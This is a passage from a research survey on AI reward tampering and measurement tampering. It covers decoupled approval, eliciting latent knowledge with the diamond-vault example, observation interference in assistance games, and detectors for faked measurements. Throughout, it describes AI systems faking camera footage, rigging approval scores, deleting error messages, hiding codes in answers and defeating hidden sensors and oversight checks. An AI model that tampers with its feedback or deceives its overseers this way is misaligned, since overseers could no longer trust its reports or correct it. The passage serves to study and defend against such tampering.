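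The difficulty is that each state reports only on itself. The vault robot receives a reward for covering the lens only while the lens is covered, when the reward is least reliable. The solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. If at most $q$ states give false reports, the agent can learn every true reward provided that, for each state, it can get a report from

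- at least one state known to be safe, or
- more than $2q$ different states.

Under the second condition, the robot can rely on a majority vote. If at most two rooms give false reports, the robot can ask about the covered lens in five rooms, and at least three answers will be true. Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the robot receives them back in the laboratory. Stories about good and bad behaviour can meet the second, since an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe any situation. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because it mostly provides information about situations close to the current one.

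The theorem guarantees success in a finite time, but that time may be long. For a five-by-five grid with five possible actions, the bound in the proof is roughly $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps, though a sensible agent would need far fewer. The voting also works only if the errors depend on where the robot is when it asks. If the owner can't tell a glass copy from a diamond, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room.

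More importantly for sensor tampering, the theorem assumes the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the state signal is corrupted, or when the agent can influence the corruption, for example by building a delusion box around itself. Their remedy uses empirical feedback that still works to repair value feedback.

Where cross-checking isn't possible, they suggest that the agent should optimise less. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, so it may avoid a corrupt state even if that state has the highest observed reward. They tested this in a grid world with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. The table gives average rewards over 100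 runs of a million steps for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and for a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilising, observed | Quantilising, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.979 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.944 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better when there were several good tiles, but its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile it did little better than Q-learning, although a threshold of 0.2 raised its true reward to 0.378. Random choice helps only when good options outnumber corrupt ones. The agent also couldn't make the corrupt tile more attractive in these experiments.

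### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns decoupled feedback into a practical training method. The feedback is a person's approval of an action, which accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the most approved action at each step.

The safest way to collect approval would be to have the agent propose each action and wait for a score before acting. Even if the agent then tampered with the scoring, that action would already have its score. But a person would have to respond before every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by drawing two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training then applies the REINFORCE update to $k$ instead of $a$, using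 the approval score received, even if tampering has changed it.

Suppose the vault robot can either patrol or rig the guard's approval button so that it adds 10 to every score. The guard's honest score is 1 for patrolling and 0 for rigging the button, and the robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| Method | Average score for patrolling | Average score for rigging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: score the action taken | 1 | 10 |
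| Decoupled: score the action asked about | 6 | 5 |

Under the standard method, rigging the button raises that action's own score, so training reinforces it. Under the decoupled method, rigging adds 10 points in half of all cases, whichever action the robot asks about. This raises both averages by 5 and leaves patrolling ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would have been without tampering. This works even if the guard doesn't recognise tampering, as long as the honest scores favour the intended task.

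They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind built for studying tampering, with neural networks as the agents. Standard reinforcement learning led to tampering, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well on the task. According to the paper, this was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning. However, in the version based on Q-learning, leaving out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action could make the agent converge on tampering.

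The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, whatever the robot asks about. If the robot persuaded the guard that rigging the button was a good idea, only the score for rigging would rise. If it rose by 10 points, rigging would average 5 and patrolling 1, and training would again reinforce the tampering. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate this assumption.

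The theory also assumes that the person knows the environment well enough to give accurate approval, and the experiments used an artificial approval signal that met this condition. A guard who sees the vault only through a monitor may not know enough. If the robot proposes replacing the diamond with a glass copy and describes only how the pedestal will look afterwards, the guard may honestly approve. Nobody has corrupted the score, so decoupling does not help, and training makes the robot more likely to carry out the plan.

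## The diamond in the vault and the overseer's cameras

A guard watching a monitor can judge only what the monitor shows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into the research problem of how to train an AI system to tell people what it has worked out about the world, including what their cameras miss. Their main example is a diamond in a vault.

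In their version, the vault itself is the machine, a building full of sensors, locks and motors that can stop a skilled thief but are too complicated for the owner to operate. An AI operates them with the help of a predictor, a model that takes the latest camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the footage that will follow. People rate some of these forecasts by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating.

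The owner can therefore use plans that nobody could follow step by step. Even if a plan consists of ten thousand motor commands, anyone can check whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end of the film. But some plans only make the film look right. One might let the thief in at the back and slide a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor would correctly forecast footage of a diamond, and that footage would get a top rating. If 10 of the available plans stop the thief, 1,000 fake the footage, and the planner breaks ties at random, it will pick a fake 99% of the time.

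The predictor forecasts that the picture will stay the same after the thief has gone, so it seems to have information that something is covering the lens. If the owner could get an honest answer about whether the camera shows what is really in the room, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

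### Two reporters that agree on every label

The owner's questions go to a reporter, a model trained to answer them from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues start with the most obvious way to train one. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. People answer questions about clips of the vault, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

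One reporter that would pass this training is the direct translator, which reports the state of the world as the predictor represents it. Another is the human simulator, which reports what a human looking at the sensors would believe.

Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by imagining that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by arrows showing what depends on what. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the points where the predictor's network locates the diamond and converts them into a value of the human's variable. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what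 a person would conclude from them.

| What happens in the vault | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked picture | Yes | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

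The two reporters differ only in the last row, for which the owner has no reliable labels. They have the same loss on every clip in the training set, so the labels can't determine which of them will result from training. Labelling errors would even favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 1 clip in 100, the direct translator disagrees with 1% of the labels, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and disagrees with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, since the problem is hard enough without them.

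They look for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible, but it needn't be likely. They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people, with little time to find another. Such a counterexample therefore shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, and the method might still work on most systems people build.

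### More sensors, and sensors held back

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might fool every camera, and an owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the security system is in an unstable position. Sending a person to look has the same problem, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

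The owner could also keep some sensors secret. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers extra instruments whose readings go to the people who label the clips but not into the predictor's training. The labels would then catch some tampering that the main camera missed. But the reporter could become a better human simulator, estimating what all the instruments would show and what a person would conclude from them. It could use the owner's past behaviour to estimate where the hidden instruments are, and the estimate wouldn't have to be perfect.

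A 2022 forum post, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, proposes training the predictor to forecast every sensor while letting the planner choose plans using only some of them. A planner that uses only the camera gains nothing by also fooling a scale under the pedestal. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera but no weight on the scale, the owner has evidence of tampering before the plan begins.

The planner might still fool the scale by accident. As *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* acknowledges, the easiest plan may be one that fools every sensor at once, such as making a counterfeit diamond. The method works best when the hidden sensors measure something quite different from the other sensors, so that faking one reading does not fake the rest. It also becomes less useful if the owner keeps adjusting the system until the warnings stop, because the adjustments may select for plans that the hidden sensors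 miss.

Another approach is to look for evidence after the plan has run. An AI could design an experiment, such as an X-ray of the pedestal, to show the owner that something is wrong. But an AI that can design such experiments could also propose one that tampers with the sensors, producing signs of trouble in a vault where nothing is wrong. The owner might therefore count a vault as suspicious only if a short experiment finds a problem.

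The Alignment Research Center shows how this could fail. If tampering for $10N + 100$ steps takes $N$ steps to expose, then 200 steps of tampering take only 10 to expose, but 3,100 steps take 300, which is longer than the 200 steps of tampering would take in an untouched vault. The most heavily falsified vault would then look safer than an untouched one. In the worst case, no experiment would expose the tampering, because the AI has replaced both the sensors and the controls with a convincing simulation, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

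### Labellers who know more

Labels that are correct even when the footage is misleading would distinguish the two reporters. To get such labels, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the clips truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the clip wrong, so training rejects it.

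Training wouldn't reject a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred cameras, because that reporter answers every training question as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the vault AI uses an attack that no human operator could have devised, such as one that relies on an unknown fact about transistors.

AI assistants might teach people about transistors, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest. Even so, training a network to make good predictions may take much less computation than producing an explanation that people can follow. In their example, a program that predicts how proteins fold and also explains why could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts. An owner with a limited budget might then have a predictor that anticipates attacks even the best-informed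 labeller can't understand.

People could also stop relying on explanations and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, an approach known as imitative generalisation. They would then have all the predictor's knowledge, but perhaps in a form that has no variable for "diamond" or "thief". A person using such a model could predict every camera frame and still not know whether to label the diamond as present. Hibbard's plan to match a specification to a learned model would also need the missing translation between human concepts and the model's variables.

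### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If better labels aren't enough, the owner can penalise a property that human simulators have and direct translators lack. Complexity looks promising, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor.

A penalty on size can fail because the human simulator's size is fixed, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor. If simulating a person takes 10 million parameters and translation takes 1% as many parameters as the predictor has, then a predictor with 100 million parameters needs a translator with only 1 million, and the penalty favours the translator. A predictor with 10 billion parameters needs a translator with 100 million, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

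Penalising computation time runs into a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The direct translator could keep this advantage if the training questions required hard enough inferences, but Christiano and colleagues could neither show nor rule out that such questions exist.

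"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters for using information that appears late in the predictor's calculations. The predictor presumably works out that the thief has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter can answer sooner. But a careful thief might first tamper with the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and only then decide whether to steal. In that case, it's certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe before it's settled whether it is. A reporter can then avoid the penalty by giving the owner's future belief as its answer.

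### Sensitivity to hidden changes and the prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to join the game, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that survived every counterexample known at the time. A proposal could win without solving the problem if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

One group of entries started from two vaults with identical footage, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, but a direct translator gives different answers because the predictor's internal state differs. These entries therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with that state even when the footage stays the same.

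The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could earn this reward. Suppose a person watching a certain clip would put the chance of an invisible theft at 10%. The reporter can use the details of the predictor's state as a source of randomness and report a theft in 10% of such clips. Its answers then vary with the state, as the reward requires, but have nothing to do with which diamonds are missing.

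The largest group of prizewinners tried to prevent this by requiring the answers to be useful to another AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help with that, but a reporter could hide a code in its answers. If the owner cannot check whether a rat ran behind the wall, the reporter can use its "yes" or "no" to that question to pass on other information. Consistency checks would make such codes harder to construct, though perhaps not impossible.

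Another entry proposed requiring answers to change continuously. Suppose a series of thieves slide a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until one is so fast that the screen goes up between two frames. The vault hardly changes from one attempt to the next, so a direct translator's answers hardly change either. A human simulator reports a theft every time until the last attempt, when it reports that all is well. Training could penalise such jumps, but this requires a measure of how much the vault has changed, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state but makes it describe a very different vault.

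The contest drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries, and said that most of the proposals explored ideas it had already considered. The contest therefore ended without a method that works in the worst case, but it didn't show that none exists. Before the contest, Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

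### What the predictor has to know

All of these proposals assume that the predictor represents the theft internally. Its training rewarded it only for forecasting footage, so it will have learned to represent thefts only if doing so improved its forecasts.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case for knowledge, rather than defining it formally. Among other things, the fact has to matter for the predictor's loss, and some feature of the predictor's calculations has to lower that loss by tracking the fact.

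Suppose two predictors both know that a screen covers the lens, but only one can tell whether the thief took the diamond. The better-informed predictor's average loss is lower by at most the information that the footage carries about the theft, which is the expected information gain that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's knowledge-seeking agent maximises. Suppose also that half of the screened clips involve a theft, and that in 10% of those the screen later tears and shows an empty pedestal. If nothing else in the footage depends on the theft, knowing about it lowers the average loss by about 0.05 bits per clip, a small difference that training could pick up over millions of clips. If the screen never tears, the difference is zero, and a predictor could forecast the faked footage perfectly without representing the theft. Everitt and colleagues' grid-world agent could lose track of the real diamonds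 for the same reason if its fake ones were permanent.

Even then, the predictor may contain enough information to be useful. To forecast a frozen picture, it has to represent in some form that the picture no longer responds to what happens in the room. An honest answer about the camera would give the owner enough reason to reject the plan, whether or not the diamond was still there.

A glass copy on the pedestal is a harder case because the camera is working properly. If no training footage depended on the difference between glass and diamond, the predictor may not distinguish them. Even a perfect direct translator couldn't help then, because the predictor would contain no information about the difference to elicit.

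The assumption is more plausible when the plan is new. A predictor that has seen a hundred thieves use the same screen can learn that a certain movement of the motors leads to a still picture. It can't use that pattern to predict the result of a trick nobody has tried, so it probably needs a model of how the lens, the screen and the thief interact. Such a model would have to keep track of objects that are out of sight, since they often reappear, and nothing in particular would make it lose track of a diamond in a bag. Long clips, varied scenes and many different sensors each make the predictor more likely to represent the theft, while short clips, a single camera and familiar tricks make it less likely.

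A predictor might also represent the knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes. The information about individuals would be implicit, and extracting it would take a complicated translation. ARC's related approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, has the more modest goal of determining whether the predictor predicts a good picture for the usual reasons.

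### When a well-meaning assistant hides something

The vault AI fakes footage because its plans are rated on the footage they produce. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an AI that completely shares the owner's goals sometimes has reason to interfere with what the owner sees.

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The assistant has to learn this during the game, and each player may see only part of the situation.

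The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action when another was available that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative view. A view with probabilities $\hat P$ is at most as informative as a view with probabilities $P$ if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the true state $s$. That is, there has to be a random rule $F$ such that

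$$\hat P(\hat o \mid s) = \sum_o F(\hat o \mid o)\,P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Covering half of a monitor is interference, because anyone with the full picture could produce the half-covered view, but someone who sees only that view can't recover the rest. Showing photographic negatives isn't interference, because they lose no information.

In one of their examples, a user wants to install CUDA, a software package, and looks at a list of available versions. The assistant can see which versions work with the user's other software, but it can't tell the user. It can only hide versions from the list. Suppose five versions are available and two work. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, the user always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of strategies requires the assistant to hide something.

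This appears to contradict Good's theorem that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. A user who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't withhold information in this sense.

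They also show that the assistant has no need to hide individual items if it has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited messages. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because messages take time to read and the human may not understand them.

Sometimes the assistant lacks information that the human has. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly about the brand of processor. Both available machines are built around ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types of machine on her behalf, so it falsely displays one of them as a graphics machine and watches which she picks.

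This is closer to a lie than hiding items on a list, since the user sees a machine that doesn't exist. It's worth doing in the example only because she cares so little about the brand. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help, because she has the information it lacks. The incentive to tamper goes away if both sides can send messages, or if she is willing to pick a machine she likes less as a signal. Emmons and colleagues consider such signalling implausible without an agreed code. They also note that asking her each time would be tedious if the assistant had many decisions to make.

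Human error provides another reason to interfere. Emmons and colleagues model an error-prone user who chooses an option of value $u$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The user has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, the user treats the better setting as worth 4, the average. For $\beta = 1$, the expected results are

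$$\text{summary: } 4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac12\cdot\frac{e}{e+1} + \tfrac12\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1} \approx 3.86.$$

The manual does slightly worse because a user who learns that the better setting is worth only 1 often picks the wrong one. Neither side has private information to share, so messages don't remove the incentive. This result depends on the model of user error, and Emmons and colleagues didn't test it on people.

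In one simulation, a user chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The user sees one number for each product. The assistant sees the other number for some of the products, and it can hide products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more useful hiding became, up to a limit, because each hidden product also wasted some of what the user knew. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice for the user.

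A blanket rule against interference would forbid some useful filtering. But an overseer can't tell from a short list whether the assistant removed bad options or inconvenient ones. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing systems that disclose any interference and let users override it.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

Developers usually can't reward an assistant for the human's true satisfaction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training rewards whatever they appear to prefer. *When your AI deceives you* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. Emmons and colleagues report that the paper proves this can lead to two kinds of failure. In "deceptive inflating", the system makes its performance look better than it is. In "overjustification",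 it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, as when a guard spends the night writing reports about patrols instead of patrolling.

One of Lang and colleagues' examples is a system that hides error messages to get better feedback. Emmons and colleagues reach the opposite result in a similar assistance game. An assistant tries to install a program, which works half the time, and can choose whether to turn on a log of the result. The user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, and not running it gives 0. Without the log, running the experiment gives an average reward of −0.5, so the user shouldn't run it. With the log, the user runs it only when it will work, which gives an average reward of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns on the log and reveals its failures.

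In a variant that compares the two cases, an assistant can delete error messages. A rater gives 1 for a success message, 0 for an error and 0.8 for no message, because the absence of a message has meant success four times out of five in the past. A user with the same belief runs the experiment when the log shows neither message.

| Assistant | Average score from the rater | Average reward in the assistance game |
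|---|---|---|
| Shows every message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletes error messages | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The assistant completes the same number of installations whether or not it deletes the errors from the log. A rater who sees only the log scores it higher when it deletes them, so RLHF would favour deletion. In the assistance game, deletion lowers the reward because the user goes on to run experiments that fail.

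The deletion stops helping the assistant once people know about it, because they would then read silence as failure, and both columns would show 0.5 in both rows. Emmons and colleagues prove in general that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with observations. If training keeps changing the policy, the human only needs to know the starting policy, training's update rule, and how the game works. For a large neural network, developers know the update rule exactly, but nobody can work out in their head what policy it will produce, so a rater looking at a silent log has to guess.

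## Datasets and methods for detecting tampered measurements

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC described in 2022, looks inside the vault's predictor to check whether it forecasts a picture of the diamond for the usual reason. The approach begins with ordinary cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In this footage, the views from several cameras fit together, and the diamond keeps the same shape and position from one frame to the next. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this pattern, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast in each new case. If it doesn't, they would treat the case as suspect, even if they had no idea what the thief had done.

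In ARC's example, the normal explanation for an unchanging picture is that light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation fails. It also fails if a photograph covers the lens, since light from the pedestal no longer reaches the camera.

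This approach flags unusual processing by the predictor, rather than unusual inputs as ordinary anomaly detection does. A vault with a new carpet is an unusual input, but this approach should not flag it, because the predictor would still forecast a diamond for the usual reason.

ARC also suggests a small test case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Two sensors sit on a diagonal, 50 rows and 50 columns apart. A "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally. In every training example where the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has passed over both. In a new example, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The readings are identical, so a detector has to tell the cases apart by how the model calculated the readings.

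ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for a model's important behaviour would be impossible. It also encouraged experiments with methods that might work in practice without a full theory.

### Four datasets

Roger and colleagues built four text datasets for experiments on detecting tampered measurements. Each example has a text describing what happened, several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred, and a true answer that the detector never sees in training.

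The examples are divided into a trusted set and an untrusted set. Trusted examples are simple enough for overseers to follow, so every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set is wider and harder, and it contains unlabelled tampering. When all the measurements look good, the example is a real positive if they do so because the outcome occurred, and a fake positive if the outcome didn't occur.

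This split imitates a plausible course of training. An AI might first learn to copy human demonstrations, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. Reinforcement learning might then lead it to behave in ways that people no longer understand.

The vault dataset consists of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that starts with one diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that can change the list. Three measurements check the highest shine and the highest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

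In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list and the robber takes the last item. The robber leaves with the glass, and the diamond passes all three checks.

In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also rewrites the shine check to always return the diamond's value, and the description to always mention a diamond. The robber again takes the last item, which this time is the diamond. The rock passes the hardness check, and the rewritten code makes the other two checks pass.

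Roger and colleagues generated these programs from 29 easy and 76 hard templates for actions. The trusted examples use only easy templates, which never make a measurement positive when the diamond is gone. The dataset has eight variants, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard templates. Each variant has 5,000 trusted examples, half of them with the diamond still in the vault, and 20,000 untrusted examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% fail every measurement, and 15% pass some measurements and fail others.

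The generated stories are about an AI that has to earn a set profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. In one fake positive, the AI copies the bank's website and emails the auditor a false new address for the site. It also invents transaction records and prepares synthetic voices to answer the auditor's calls. GPT-4 wrote the stories and predicted what the auditor would find. The ground-truth labels are also GPT-4's judgments of whether the money was really there. To make the task harder, the untrusted set includes many honest plans that sound like tampering, such as making the profit by hacking.

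The text-properties dataset is more artificial. Each example lists conditions that a passage might meet and the changes to make to the passage for each one it meets. The detector must determine whether the passage meets the last condition. If it does, the revised passage gains expressions of joy, confident predictions and a reference to a film, and three measurements test for these. Other conditions can trigger similar changes, such as adding "hopeful and happy anticipation", so the revised passage may pass all three measurements even if the original didn't meet the last condition.

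In the function-correctness dataset, the outcome is whether a program does what its description asks, and the measurements are test results. For example, a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first would pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contains only programs of four lines or fewer.

Roger and colleagues further trained a language model to predict the measurements in each dataset, including the tampered ones. They chose the smallest model that could do this reasonably well. The table gives AUROC scores for these predictions. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The percentages are shares of all training examples.

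| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Untrusted real positives | Fake positives | Model size (parameters) | AUROC for individual measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault code | 25,000 per variant | 20% | 32% | 8% | 350 million | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% | 1.4 billion | 0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% | 7 billion | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% | 2 billion | 0.77 |

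The lower scores matter for what follows, because a predictor that often gets the measurements wrong may not have worked out what happened.

### Turning a predictor into a detector

The detector must rank real positives above fake ones. Roger and colleagues score it by AUROC on only these two groups, because the danger is that an overseer rewards a fake positive.

One baseline trains a new model on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. In that set, the measurements are all positive exactly when the outcome occurred, so the model could learn to predict either one. It is more likely to learn to predict the outcome if that is easier to compute than the measurements.

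Another baseline uses the probability the predictor assigns to all the measurements being positive. This probability may be slightly lower when positive measurements depend on three separate tricks working than when the diamond is there.

Most of the other methods use probes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its output from them. A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from these numbers. The most direct method trains a probe on the trusted set and leaves the predictor unchanged. But the predictor learned to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, so its activations must contain that prediction, and the probe may find it instead of the truth.

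**Probing for evidence of tampering** uses the examples in which the measurements disagree. If the shine check is positive and the hardness check is negative, something like tampering has probably happened. The method trains a probe to distinguish these examples (about 3,000 in the vault) from trusted ones (about 5,000). The hope is that the probe learns what tampering looks like in general and can recognise it even when the tampering falsifies every measurement.

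**Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, which are an unlabeled mix of real and fake positives. It helps only if the fakes differ more from the trusted positives than the real ones do, so that the probe gives the fakes a higher probability of being untrusted.

**Probing after concept erasure** first removes the unwanted answer from the activations. It takes the average activations of untrusted examples that pass every measurement, subtracts the average of those that don't, and deletes the resulting direction $d$ from each example's activations $z$:

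$$z' = z - \frac{\langle z, d\rangle}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d.$$

A probe trained on the trusted set then has to rely on what is left. Suppose, for example, that the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if all the measurements are positive and −1 if not, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if not. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, −1) and an ordinary theft is (−1, −1).

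If half of the untrusted positives are fake, their average is (1, 0), and $d$ is (2, 1). Deleting $d$ leaves one direction, along which real positives are at 0.45, thefts at −0.45 and fake positives at −1.34. A probe that learns from the trusted set to put real positives above thefts will put the fakes lowest. If there are no fakes, $d$ is (2, 2), and deleting it moves real positives and thefts to the same point, so the probe can't learn anything from the trusted set. This fits the finding that the method did best when fakes were common relative to real positives.

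**Exclusion fine-tuning** changes the predictor itself. Suppose the predictor expects a measurement to be positive if the diamond is there ($D$) or if it notices a clue $c_i$ that someone has faked that measurement. Then

$$\text{all measurements positive} = D \lor (c_1 \land c_2 \land c_3).$$

The method keeps training the predictor on the individual measurements, but it doesn't train the overall answer on untrusted examples that pass every measurement. Those are the only examples where the overall answer might need the clues. The link from $D$ to the overall answer should then remain, but the link from the clues might not. The method fails if the model calculates its overall answer from its predictions of the individual measurements, because those predictions still use the clues.

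### How well the detectors worked

The methods did best on the vault code, where four of them beat both baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89.

Roger and colleagues estimate the best possible result with a probe trained on the true labels, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They contradict themselves about how close the methods come to it. In describing the vault results, they write that no method comes close to this probe, but in a summary table and in their discussion they write that the methods almost match it. Either way, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 ranks a fake above a real positive in 7% of pairs.

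An overseer using such a detector has to choose a score below which to reject examples. Roger and colleagues did this without true labels by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the positives and treating the lower-scoring curve as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence-of-tampering probe let through 3.8%, and the dirtiness probe let through 3.5%.

Catching so many fakes also means rejecting real positives. If the scores for real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that lets through 5% of fakes also rejects about a third of real positives. In the vault's training set, that detector would cut the share of fakes among accepted positives from 20% to about 2%. Roger and colleagues consider rejecting real positives the less serious error, because withholding reward from good work does less harm than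 rewarding a fake.

The vault results held up in several variations. The detectors did about as well on programs that used the left-out templates, so they had not just memorised specific tricks. Replacing Python's keywords with arbitrary letters also made little difference, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data and little on its earlier training on code. With smaller models that had little earlier training on code, scores fell and depended heavily on which templates were missing.

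In half of the generated programs, the diamond stayed in the vault and there was some tampering, but at least one measurement would have been positive without the tampering. Roger and colleagues kept these programs in the training data but removed them from the test, because either classification would be acceptable. This made the vault test cleaner than a real one would be, and the scores don't measure how well a detector handles a robot that guards the diamond and also fakes a reading as a precaution.

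On the generated stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but fell far short of a probe trained on the true labels, which was almost perfect. Some methods that learned from the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fakes above real positives. The trusted stories were all in very simple English, and what these methods learned from them was misleading on the harder stories.

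The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines on text properties but did much worse than the probe trained on true labels. No method beat the baselines on function correctness. Even training on the true labels worked poorly there, so the failure may be due more to the difficulty of judging programs than to the methods.

### Traces of failed tampering

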